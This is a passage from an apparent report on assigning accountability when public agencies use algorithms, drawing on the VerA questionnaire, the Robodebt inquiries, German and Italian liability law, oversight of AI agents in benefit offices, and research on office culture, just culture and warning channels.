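A shorter German version, *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), refers to a person's practical power to decide. The word "practical" matters in a case like Poland's, where the rules allowed counsellors to change any profile but they often could not do so in practice. A fair employer would hold them responsible for much less than the formal rules implied.

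The principle is a moral claim, and people can abuse it. A manager who avoids learning about a problem has little practical power to solve it, but only because she never asked. People should therefore answer for failing to ask, report or object when they could have. The principle also sets only an upper limit on responsibility, so an agency could comply by holding nobody responsible for anything. It needs a second rule, that whoever controls part of the system answers for that part, even if they never see a case.

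### Many hands

Suppose an agency that pays housing benefit uses a tool to compare the income each household declares with payroll records. The tool recommends continuing, reducing or stopping the benefit, and an official decides. A cleaner receives three months' back pay at once, and the tool recommends stopping her benefit. The supplier had written the program to treat a single large payment as regular income. The data team knew that employers sometimes pay late but had not flagged such payments. The system owner had lowered the cut-off to find more overpayments, and the team leader had set a target of 60 cases a day. The official confirmed the recommendation.

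Any of the five might have prevented the mistake, and each can truthfully say the same of the other four. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which a group is responsible together but nobody can work out each member's share. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish it from a "responsibility vacuum", which arises when an organisation never settles who is responsible for what. An agency can prevent a vacuum by naming who is responsible for each task before it starts using the tool. That does not fully solve the problem of many hands, because an error can result from several tasks that were each done reasonably well. Somebody also has to answer for how the tasks work together, and the system owner is best placed to do that.

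Accountability requires more than naming the people responsible. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies this definition to public agencies. Publishing a tool's error rate does not make an agency accountable unless somebody can demand an explanation and act on it.

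Busuioc adds that when an algorithm advises and an official decides, an explanation has to cover both how the algorithm arrived at its output and what part that output played in the official's decision. The official can explain only her own decision. She did not design the algorithm or choose its data, so a court or ombudsman that questions only her will learn little about why the algorithm was wrong.

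Drawing on a review of how organisations use the terms "responsibility" and "accountability", Adensamer and colleagues note that a manager can delegate responsibility for a task but usually not the accountability that comes with her position. If the system owner asks the supplier to test the tool and the test is poor, the supplier has failed at the task, but the system owner still has to explain to the agency head why she relied on it.

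### Mapping the roles with VerA

Adensamer and colleagues developed an online questionnaire called VerA with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. The user first lists every person and group involved with the algorithm. The user then records who decides whether to adopt it, fits it into the organisation's work, develops it, uses it, keeps it secure, manages the data and evaluates the results.

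The next questions are about who must solve the problem and bear the consequences if, for example, the tool misses its targets or staff use it incorrectly. The user then enters who may stop the tool, change how the organisation uses it, correct the data or order security measures. Finally, she records which groups can report problems or complain to each other. The default answer is "Nobody", so any question that hasn't been considered shows up as a gap.

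VerA compares the answers and lists possible problems under six headings:

| What the answers show | Why it may cause trouble |
|---|---|
| A task has no name beside it | Nobody will do it |
| The evaluator also has another task | She may be judging her own work |
| Someone answers for an area but has no task there | She may not know what is happening |
| Nobody answers for a certain kind of problem | Nobody will repair it |
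| Someone answers for an area but cannot change anything in it | She takes the blame for other people's choices |
| Two groups have no channel for reports or complaints | Warnings will not arrive |

In the German version, Adensamer and colleagues apply VerA to a fictional recruitment agency that hires an outside company to build a tool for matching people with vacancies. Two of the agency's four owners run the project. VerA shows that nobody is responsible for fitting the tool into existing work or for handling data-protection complaints. One owner would help to evaluate a system whose data and security she also manages. VerA does not show how the project's working group fits into the firm's hierarchy. Adensamer and colleagues present the results as a prompt for further thought, not a full assessment.

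The pandemic prevented a planned test of VerA in real organisations, so discussions with researchers and representatives of employers and employees took its place. VerA's questions about authority cover stopping the tool and correcting data, but not whether an official can override a single output or has time to check it. An agency whose reviewers have a working override button but only four minutes per case could therefore pass without a warning. An agency using VerA should add questions about the minutes available per case and the share of overrides that managers reverse, since these are better measures of officials' practical power than a job description.

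### Who answers for what in one benefit system

For the housing benefit tool, the agency might divide accountability like this:

| Role | Controls | Answers for | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The decision on a case, within the time allowed | A sound check, and reporting suspected faults | Team leader, and an assessor from another office | Feedback, retraining, discipline for repeated poor checks |
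| Team leader | Workload, and the response to overrides | Time to check cases, and passing on reports | Head of operations | Poor appraisal, loss of the supervisory post |
| System owner | Cut-offs, screens, override rules, suspension | The error rate, and whether review works | Agency head and internal audit | An order to correct the tool, removal as owner |
| Data team | Data feeds and the matching of records | Complete and current data, and warnings about gaps | System owner | A correction plan with a deadline, poor appraisal |
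| Supplier | The program and its updates | Passing agreed tests, and disclosing known faults | System owner, through the contract | Repairs at its own cost, withheld payment, loss of the contract |
| Agency head | Staff numbers, targets, the choice of system owner | Lawful use, enough reviewers, true answers to oversight bodies | Minister, ombudsman, auditors and courts | Public criticism, dismissal |
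| Minister | Policy, funding, proposals for new law | The legal basis, and savings targets that leave room for review | Parliament | Public criticism, loss of office |

The cleaner does not appear under "to whom" because she should not have to find out which of seven parties made the mistake. She complains to the agency, which corrects the decision and then works out internally who has to explain the mistake. The supplier's row depends entirely on the contract. If the agency signed a contract that does not require the supplier to disclose faults, the agency head and the system owner have to answer for that omission.

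A first draft of such a table will probably have gaps. Suppose it makes the data team responsible only for loading a payroll file each month. In March the file lists one large employer's wages twice, and the tool recommends stopping benefit for 300 of that employer's workers. The tax office sends a corrected file a week later, but nobody loads it, because loading corrections is nobody's job. The data team says it loaded the monthly file on time, and the supplier says its program processed what it received.

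To close the gap, the agency could make the data team responsible for loading corrections within two days and let it put the affected cases on hold. If the team couldn't hold cases, 300 households would be exposed during those two days. Reviewers also need a direct way to reach the data team, since several of them may notice the doubled wages before the tax office does.

The same draft might overload the reviewer by making her answer for "the correctness of every decision". She handles 60 cases a day, has time to check only 20 of them properly, and cannot see the payroll records behind the output. The agency can increase her power by showing her the records and cutting her caseload to 20 a day, or it can reduce her responsibility by making her answer only for the 20 cases she checks and the system owner answer for the other 40.

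Reducing the reviewer's responsibility costs less but seems to serve the 40 households poorly, since they still get no proper check. However, it shifts the reason to complain about the workload from the reviewer to the system owner. The reviewer could not hire more staff or limit the tool to simpler cases, whereas the owner can do some of this and ask the agency head for the rest. The owner will probably ask more urgently once the errors count against her.

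### Robodebt: how the checks failed

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, had people in most of these roles, but for years nobody effectively answered for it. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had earned more than they reported. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and DHS checked these reports against tax records of their annual income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how the program spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If this average exceeded what a person had reported for a fortnight, the program prompted her to prove that her report was correct. If she did not, DHS demanded repayment.

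Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefit for the second half and truthfully reported no earnings. The program would average her earnings over the whole year, giving A$1,000 a fortnight, and count that amount as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefit.

DHS staff had used averaging before, but only as a last resort in a manual process. The new program made it the automatic default. According to both the National Anti-Corruption Commission and the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, two of the officials involved honestly believed that the change made no difference in principle. The arithmetic was the same, but officials no longer had to look for better evidence before using it. Recipients had to find that evidence instead, and might need payslips from as far back as 2010. Staff could in theory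 still override a debt notice, but management's volume targets discouraged them from doing so, as the EDPS describes.

Lawyers and policy officials could have stopped the scheme earlier. Lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. Policy officials at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for that law, at first thought Parliament would have to change it. In early 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, misled them by saying that the scheme would not involve averaging. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

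Public criticism grew in 2016, and DHS paused the program in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Serena Wilson, a senior official at DSS, then intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April that the program complied with the law. DHS resumed averaging in August and continued until after the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected.

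In Bovens's terms, the Ombudsman was a proper forum and asked the right question, but it could not judge an actor's conduct because she gave it false information. Front-line and junior staff had also properly raised concerns, but nobody had listened, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's statement on the conduct inquiries. Kathryn Campbell, who headed DHS until 2017, received complaints from whistle-blowers early that year. The inquiries concluded that she had not responded to them sufficiently, and had created and allowed a culture that kept the department from properly considering problems with the scheme.

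### Robodebt: who answered for it

The Royal Commission found in its July 2023 report that the scheme was flawed from the outset, did not calculate income as the law required, and was frequently inaccurate. It also named people for further investigation, in a chapter that was sealed until 2026.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 of the 16 current and former public servants investigated had breached the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in total. Campbell committed 12 of these breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, committed 13. Leon had told the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was not uncertain, and had been slow to seek and act on the Solicitor-General's advice. Others had misled ministers, failed to pass on well-founded doubts about the law, or told staff not to consult colleagues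 who could have corrected the advice.

Few of the twelve received a formal penalty at work. Eight, including both former heads of DHS, had already left the public service. The inquiries recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the other four, but one retired before the penalty took effect. For five years, those who left must disclose the finding if asked when they apply to work for the public service. Former agency heads had argued that the law did not allow an inquiry into their conduct, and Parliament amended it in August 2024 to remove the doubt.

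The taskforce also faced the problem of many hands. The broadcaster SBS reports that the taskforce held no single person wholly to blame and described a chain of individual failures that led to wider problems. SBS also quotes its conclusion that public servants had lost their objectivity.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates serious corruption in the federal government, at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that one reason was that it could not impose sanctions. After a reconsideration, it began an investigation in April 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026, almost eleven years after the Cabinet committee's approval.

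The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson, who had both retired, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made and the remaining evidence was too weak. The commission also stressed that serious maladministration is often not corruption, so its decision on Campbell does not contradict the conduct inquiries' findings of breaches.

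The Commission's reasons for clearing Morrison apply the principle of practical power to a minister, though it did not use those terms. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. He and his colleagues met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and relied mainly on summaries from the finance department. The head of DSS had certified that the scheme needed no new law. The Commission concluded that a minister in this position could hardly have been expected to investigate the certificate, and it blamed the two departments, DSS in particular, for failing to advise him correctly.

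This is a reasonable judgement of one person's honesty, but it would be dangerous to run an agency this way. The minister relied on the head of DSS, who would have relied on Wilson, who had relied on assurances from DHS. Each could point to someone below, but nobody at the bottom knew whether the scheme was lawful. The branch that designed it had, in the Commission's words, a "profound ignorance" of social security law and had not properly involved the department's own lawyers.

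Senior people should be accountable for having a competent person check what they cannot check themselves. The Commission thought the most obvious safeguard was a written opinion from an independent lawyer, attached to any such proposal. A minister with 51 proposals cannot study the law behind each, but she can notice when an opinion is missing. The Commission made no formal recommendations because, by February 2026, the government had carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on legal advice in the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman, as well as most of those on government lawyers.

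If system owners change every two years and a fault takes three to surface, the person who set the cut-off will have left by the time the fault is found. The agency can therefore record officials' decisions while they are still there. Each departing owner could sign a list of known faults, open complaints and unresolved legal questions. The new owner could accept the list or dispute it in writing, and could not later claim not to have been told about them.

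### Laws that move responsibility upward

German law lets a civil servant pass responsibility for an instruction to her superiors through a procedure called *Remonstration*. Under section 36 of the Civil Servants Status Act, which covers state and local civil servants, and section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act, a civil servant is personally responsible for the lawfulness of her actions. If she doubts that an instruction is lawful, she must tell her immediate superior without delay. If he upholds it and she still has doubts, she must take them to the next superior up. If that superior confirms the instruction, in writing if she asks, she must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it. She must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity, or if she can recognise that it would be a criminal or regulatory offence.

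The objection procedure would not help an employment adviser who merely thinks a placement unwise, because it concerns lawfulness. But if the statute requires her to consider each person's circumstances and her manager forbids all changes to the tool's placements, she could object that the ban is unlawful. Someone above her would then have to confirm the ban in their own name or withdraw it. Other countries could adopt this procedure for algorithms by treating "follow the output" as an instruction that staff can challenge.

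The procedure has limits. The adviser has to raise her objection first with the manager, whom she may fear. If his superior confirms the ban, the adviser is safe but the jobseeker is no better off. In a case like Robodebt, such objections might have led to a signed confirmation of the scheme's legality years earlier. That would have made it much harder to say later that no one had raised the question. The objections might not have stopped the scheme, since some senior officials were willing to mislead colleagues and the Ombudsman.

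Germany also protects officials from most claims for damages. Under Article 34 of its constitution, a citizen harmed by an official's breach of duty generally claims against the state, which can recover the money from the official only if she acted with intent or gross negligence. She should therefore not have to pay for an ordinary mistake in a reasoned override. Confirming the algorithm's outputs without opening the case files might count as gross negligence, though a court would decide that on the facts. The agency can still discipline her, because Article 34 covers only damages.

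Italy temporarily went further. Its Court of Auditors can order officials to compensate the state for losses, normally if they acted with intent or gross negligence. From July 2020, Article 21 of Decree-Law 76/2020 limited this to intent for losses caused by an official's actions, but kept liability for gross negligence when the official had failed to act. The government wanted to make signing a contract safer for officials than leaving it unsigned. The measure was extended several times before Law 1/2026 replaced it. In most cases of gross negligence, the new law caps what an official must repay at 30 per cent of the loss or two years' pay, whichever is lower.

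The Italian distinction between acting and failing to act works poorly for decisions made with algorithms. An official who confirms an algorithm's output does very little, but legally she has acted by signing a decision, so a rule that protects actions would probably protect her whether she follows the tool or overrides it. To encourage careful review, a legislature would have to base protection on whether she checked the case.

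There seems to be no study of whether any of these rules makes officials more willing to override an algorithm. The survey by Artinger and colleagues offers a hint, because staff at the German public administration it covered already had this protection. Most of the managers still reported defensive decisions, but few mentioned legal consequences. The law may have removed the fear of legal consequences, or that fear may never have been the main one. Either way, limiting liability did not end defensive decisions there, so an agency should not expect legal reform to make up for hostile managers.

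### When software acts without approval for each case

Some agencies are considering AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out a series of steps on their own. In the housing benefit office, an agent might notice a difference in income, write to the employer for a payslip, update the record and send the household a new decision. If it handles 2,000 cases a day with six steps in each, it takes 12,000 steps a day. An official who reads 40 of those cases, or 2 per cent, cannot answer for the rest under the principle of Adensamer and colleagues.

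Existing controls may also come at the wrong time. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies about how they supervise digital projects. Separate units, such as those for data protection and security, approved a project when it started or changed and usually had no further involvement. Some officials reported censoring themselves or reducing a project's scope before approaching these units. Schmitz and colleagues argue that AI agents would produce far too many events to refer each one to a separate unit, so the department using an agent has to monitor it continuously, with some central control.

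This is a prediction based on experience with other technology, and all six officials came from a course that the lead author coordinated. The argument about volume is still persuasive. But the officials also said that their colleagues had heavy workloads and tended to see extra digital duties as a burden. If an agency tells caseworkers to supervise an agent on top of their ordinary work, it recreates the overload.

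The table would change most in these rows:

| Role | When an official approves each case | When an agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Answers for a sound check of each case she decides | Answers for the cases and alarms the agency assigns to her, and for stopping the agent when its rules require it |
| System owner | Answers for the error rate and the review procedure | Also answers for every action the agent may take without approval, and for the cases nobody reads |
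| Data team | Answers for the data the tool receives | Also answers for what the agent writes into the records, and for being able to reverse it |
| Supplier | Answers for agreed tests of the program | Also answers for logs that show each step and the information behind it |
| Agency head | Appoints the system owner and provides reviewers | Also approves the list of actions the agent may take alone |

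The list of permitted actions becomes the most important document because it replaces thousands of separate approvals. The agency could let the agent request payslips and draft letters, but require an official to approve any step that stops a payment or creates a debt. If 5 per cent of the 2,000 daily cases reach such a step, officials must make 100 decisions a day. At 20 minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work, or a full day for four or five people. An agency that does not have that many officials available should narrow what the agent may work on, because one person asked to approve all 100 would again be signing for decisions she cannot check.

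Agents also work across departments, which Schmitz and colleagues expect to make responsibility harder to assign. If the housing agent can change an address in a register that another department runs, a mistake there may affect someone's tax bill or school place. The owner of that register needs a row in the table and the power to cut off the agent's access. Before the agent handles its first case, the agency should also name someone to finish any cases it leaves half done when it stops, and reserve that person's time for the work. The agent might stop, for example, after writing to the employer but before telling the household.

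## Changing how managers and colleagues treat disagreement and error

A table of duties can name who must receive warnings about the algorithm, but officials deciding whether to send one also consider what happened to the last colleague who did. People usually call this the office's culture. The term is vague, but an agency can make it useful by defining administrative culture as what an outsider could observe within a month or so: what managers ask about, what they praise or punish, what colleagues do when someone disagrees with the algorithm, and what happens to warnings.

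In the employment office, such an observer might see the manager open every Monday meeting with the number of cases closed. An adviser who overrode six placements last month is teased for being soft-hearted. Colleagues tell a new starter not to override the tool until her probation ends. Someone who wrote to the system owner in spring about the missing health field is still waiting for an answer. Some Polish managers forbade overrides, but nobody in this office has, and the office manual may even encourage them.

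### Two police forces with similar software

Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared predictive policing in Berlin and Amsterdam in a 2021 article, which Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises. Both forces had built software that combines police data with public data and marks the areas where crime is statistically more likely. Meijer and colleagues chose them because their technology was comparable but their organisations differed.

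Berlin's KrimPro system forecasts burglaries. It divides the city into about 4,500 squares, each 400 metres wide, and calculates a daily risk score for each. A high-risk square keeps that label for three days. Local stations received the results as colour-coded maps in PDF files. Staff there had no training in the system, saw it as a black box and felt strong pressure to follow its advice.

Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System also produces a coloured map, but intelligence specialists read it before patrol officers do. They can choose which types of crime the map displays, and they add their own knowledge before they write weekly reports and brief officers. The force insisted that they use the system but did not check compliance as Berlin did. Most interviewees thought the system could help them, but a minority of the specialists saw no benefit in it.

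Meijer and colleagues call the Berlin system an "algorithmic cage" and the Amsterdam one an "algorithmic colleague", and conclude that algorithms do not impose one kind of organisation on a public body. The comparison supports that conclusion well, but it is weaker evidence about culture alone, because Amsterdam also had trained specialists, an adjustable map and a written policy on its use. Asking managers to be friendlier would probably not be enough to make officials elsewhere feel as free as Amsterdam's specialists. The research relied on interviews and documents, and it does not establish which police force made better decisions.

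### Putting the employer first

Officials may also follow what they think their employer wants even when nobody is pressing them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment to pay back to a lender. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these "applicants", and earned more if the person they chose performed well.

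Some professionals chose alone, and others saw recommendations from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" system used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still affected the results. Professionals who chose alone tended to favour women, but this preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory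 one. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It also reported that professionals often put company interests before fairness, though this finding comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with only 13 volunteers. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

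None of the 1,411 participants took part in the study as a public official, and the experiment did not vary what the employer wanted. Still, an agency should take the interviews seriously, because an official who sees herself as her employer's representative will look for signs of what it wants. If the only figure her manager mentions is the number of closed cases, she may reasonably conclude that the agency wants cases closed.

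### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm, whose inputs included nationality, to pick out high-risk applications for childcare benefit. Its staff then checked those applications by hand and could ask the parents for more information. The authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. Some parents went bankrupt or became ill, and some families broke up.

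The manual check did not correct the algorithm's bias. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) cites press reports that the Dutch data-protection authority found both the automated selection and the officials' investigations discriminatory. In 2017 a legal adviser at the benefits office wrote in a memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but the office did not act on her advice. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

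### Three experiments, one of them after the scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had already begun a series of experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a Dutch secondary school and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. Half learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half learned that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

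| Participants | When | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people rejected the score, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, even though the instructions called it 95 per cent accurate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than an expert. The small differences among citizens could be due to chance, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less.

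In the March 2020 experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also gave some participants a version in which the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent then followed the score, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch name. Participants seemed readier to accept a bad score when it matched a stereotype, and the source of the score made no significant difference to this. The evidence is fairly weak, because the result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had planned in advance, and lost significance when they excluded people who had not read the task properly.

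The civil servants showed the reverse pattern. When the teacher had a Moroccan surname, 5.0 per cent followed the score against the teacher, compared with 8.3 per cent when the surname was Dutch. The survey went out about two weeks after the government resigned, and a third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to the faults of algorithms. They did not test this, because they had no results for civil servants from before the scandal. One result fits the suggestion. Among the 498 officials who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. But officials may differ from other citizens in ways unrelated to the scandal.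 They may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, since the survey came from a panel linked to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider a real reaction to the scandal more likely, but can't say how long it would last.

Even a lasting reaction might not improve decisions. An official who has learned from the news that algorithms discriminate may reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and the experiment could not test for this because it did not define a right answer. Disagreement was also unusually easy, because the contradictory evidence was next to the score, no manager was watching, and rejecting the score took no longer than accepting it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how officials act when they have to disagree in front of their colleagues.

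### Just culture, with three errors classified

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit a mistake, ask a question or disagree without being humiliated or punished. An agency can't order people to believe this, but it can give them reason to by adopting a just culture, a rule from safety management of punishing recklessness but not honest error. EU law on aviation incidents, for example, protects front-line staff whose decisions fit their training and experience, but not those who are grossly negligent or break rules on purpose.

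Suppose three officials in the housing benefit office each confirm a wrong recommendation from the tool to stop a household's benefit, and each household goes two weeks without the money. In all three cases, the tool had counted back pay as regular income.

| What the official did | Would a competent colleague have done the same? | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the file and compared the payslips, but mixed up two that looked almost identical | Quite possibly | Honest error | No penalty, and a clearer label on the payslip screen |
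| Confirmed without opening the file, as her whole team does on Mondays to clear the weekend's cases | Yes, in that team | A shortcut that has become normal | Coaching for the team, while the team leader answers for the workload |
| Read the employer's letter about back pay, confirmed anyway and typed "no documents on file" | No | Recklessness and a false record | Disciplinary action |

As with the earlier rule for judging a single decision, discipline should not depend on the outcome. The official who falsified the record should be disciplined even if the household lost nothing.

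The Monday shortcut is the hardest to classify. Safety managers often ask whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same. In this team they would have, but only because everyone has the same bad habit. It would be unfair to punish one official for it, but the files would stay unread if the agency excused it. If she still doesn't open files after the agency has cut the Monday workload and coached her, she is being reckless. The team leader should not classify this case, because he knew about the shortcut and would be judging himself. Two people from other offices could classify it in an hour.

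For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people about AI in UK public services. Several said that council staff secretly used tools such as ChatGPT and put sensitive case notes into them, although national guidance forbids this. Disciplining everyone caught would probably lead staff to hide the practice more carefully. A council could instead give staff a month to disclose past use without penalty, provide an approved tool, and then enforce the rule. People whose case notes had already leaked would still have a right to know.

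Most experience with just culture comes from aviation and health care, and it may not transfer fully to a benefits agency. A pilot's carelessness endangers the pilot too, but an official who skips a file does not risk her own rent money. The agency therefore has to inspect checks more often than an airline might. The survey of German public managers offers some support for just culture in public administration, since managers whose teams looked for causes instead of culprits reported fewer defensive decisions. Lyu and colleagues also cite scholars who prefer sharing information and learning from mistakes to relying on punishment alone, but they did not test this in their interviews.

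After adopting such a rule, an agency should expect more reported errors. When the organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson studied hospital units in the 1990s, she found more recorded medication errors in the better-led ones, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A benefits office could see its monthly reports rise from four to 15 without making any more mistakes. To check whether its decisions have got worse, it can use a measure that doesn't depend on officials' willingness to report, such as the share of appeals that citizens win.

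### Regular case conferences on disagreements

At a case conference, officials discuss how they handled particular cases. Hospitals have long held such meetings about deaths and complications. In public agencies, the results seem to depend on what the meeting is about. Staff in Allegheny County felt pressured by monthly meetings about override numbers, whereas the Wisconsin child-welfare staff who met to discuss individual children liked their tool. The two tools also differed, so the meetings explain at most part of the difference in staff reactions.

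For the employment office, an hour a month and four cases would be enough to start with. The cases could include an override that corrected an error, an override that made things worse, and two placements that an adviser accepted despite her doubts, one of which turned out to be wrong. The person chairing hides how each case ended until everyone has written down a decision. The manager speaks last, or stays away for the first few months if people watch her for a reaction. For ten advisers this takes ten hours of staff time a month, plus perhaps two hours to prepare the files.

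Talking about failures can also distort later decisions. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about three algorithmic tools. She told them about a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from concerns about his school attendance. She then added that a week earlier the service had mistakenly closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several practitioners said they would now be more careful with the boy, and one said she would "naturally" consider the earlier case.

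Snow reads this as bias, though she accepts that some of it may be a sensible response to new information. If an office discussed only its worst failure, its advisers might override every similar placement for the next month. The person chairing should therefore say how common the failure is. If the tool placed 200 people with health problems in the low-support group last year and the office later found that 30 of those placements were wrong, advisers have reason to check such cases carefully, but not to reverse them all.

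Each conference should end with one request to change the tool or the procedure, addressed to a named person, with a deadline for the reply. Otherwise the advisers will discuss the same problem, such as the missing health field, again at the next conference.

### A protected channel for warnings about the system

An override corrects one case, while a warning is a report that something is wrong with the tool, its data or the way the office uses it. Germany's *Remonstration* procedure covers instructions that may be unlawful, but many warnings concern a tool that is lawful and works badly. An adviser who notices that the tool misjudges people with health problems needs a way to report this without going through a manager who dislikes overrides.

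Public agencies have often received warnings and ignored or dismissed them, as with the staff objections to Robodebt, the Dutch legal adviser's memo and the Allegheny screeners' comments about wrong scores. A new reporting form would not have helped in any of these cases. Agencies have to think more about who receives a warning and what that person must do with it.

Officials' warnings about a system should go to someone outside both their line of management and the system owner's team. American pilots, for example, send confidential reports of safety problems to a programme run by NASA, not to the aviation regulator that could penalise them. In a public agency, internal audit could receive the warnings. It would keep the sender's name confidential, acknowledge the warning within two working days, and get a written answer from the system owner within 15 working days. The owner could fix the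 problem, investigate it or reject the warning with reasons. All staff should be able to see a list of the warnings and answers without the senders' names.

Confidentiality offers less protection in a small office. If only one adviser handles jobseekers with disabilities, everyone will know who reported the health field. The agency should also protect staff who are identified. For a year after someone sends a warning, a reviewer outside the office could check any transfer, loss of duties or poor appraisal they receive. Some officials may send a warning just to get this protection, so it should not cover poor work that the agency documented before the warning.

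Some faults need the supplier's help to fix. One participant told Lyu and colleagues that councils are "sort of at the mercy of vendors" and cannot count on a timely response to their feedback. If the supplier takes nine months to add a health field, the system owner should tell staff about the delay, or they will assume that nobody read their warning. The owner should also give them a temporary rule, such as sending every jobseeker who mentions a health problem to an experienced adviser.

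### Managers who publish their own reversals

Staff will find it easier to believe a manager who says mistakes are acceptable if she admits one of her own. Suppose she refused an adviser's override for a man with epilepsy because she thought he could do delivery work. Three weeks later she read his medical letter, learned that he was not allowed to drive, and gave him the training place. She could write to the team, leaving out anything that could identify him: "I refused this override on 4 May. I had not opened the medical letter. I now read attachments before I refuse."

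The evidence for this practice is mostly indirect. The experiment with 315 managers described earlier suggests that a leader who seems authentic can make defensive decisions less likely, but the managers were responding to written scenarios. A monthly note in a benefits office could have a smaller effect, or none if staff already distrust the person who writes it.

Managers also have reason to avoid publishing their mistakes, because their own superiors may mark them down for errors. The head of the agency should therefore publish one first, and the notes should stay out of appraisals. They should also include cases in which a manager pressed someone to override and the tool was right. If the official's override proved right in every published case, staff might conclude that management now wanted more overrides.

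### Staff representatives in procurement

Reviewers often first see a tool after the agency has signed the contract, when changing it is slow and expensive. Lyu and colleagues report that councils depend on very few specialist suppliers. A council therefore probably has the most bargaining power before it signs.

Snow's interviews offer some evidence that having a say in shaping a tool affects how people use it. Nine of her 13 practitioners combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, and few simply deferred to it. These nine tended to have had opportunities to modify the tool, but they also understood it, saw value in it and found that it matched their expectations. Snow could not separate these influences with so few people, and staff at two of her four sites were not yet using the tool in everyday work. People who already favour a tool may also be more likely to help shape it.

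The employment office could put two advisers on the panel that chooses the tool, one of them elected by colleagues. They would bring 30 closed cases, including several that went wrong, to each supplier's demonstration and try to override the tool's output. If an override takes one minute with one product and nine with another, an adviser who makes six a day would spend 48 more minutes a day on overrides with the slower product, a difference that would not show up in a price comparison. The advisers could also ask for the contract to set a deadline for the supplier to answer reported faults.

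Representatives need some power over the result, which Ofqual's advisory group lacked. The agency could require the head of procurement to answer their objections in writing before signing, or let the representatives delay the purchase by a month for a further test. A full veto would be harder to justify, because staff have their own interests. An adviser on the panel might prefer a tool that sends difficult jobseekers elsewhere, so the panel also needs someone to represent the jobseekers the tool will sort.

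### When the programme becomes a slogan

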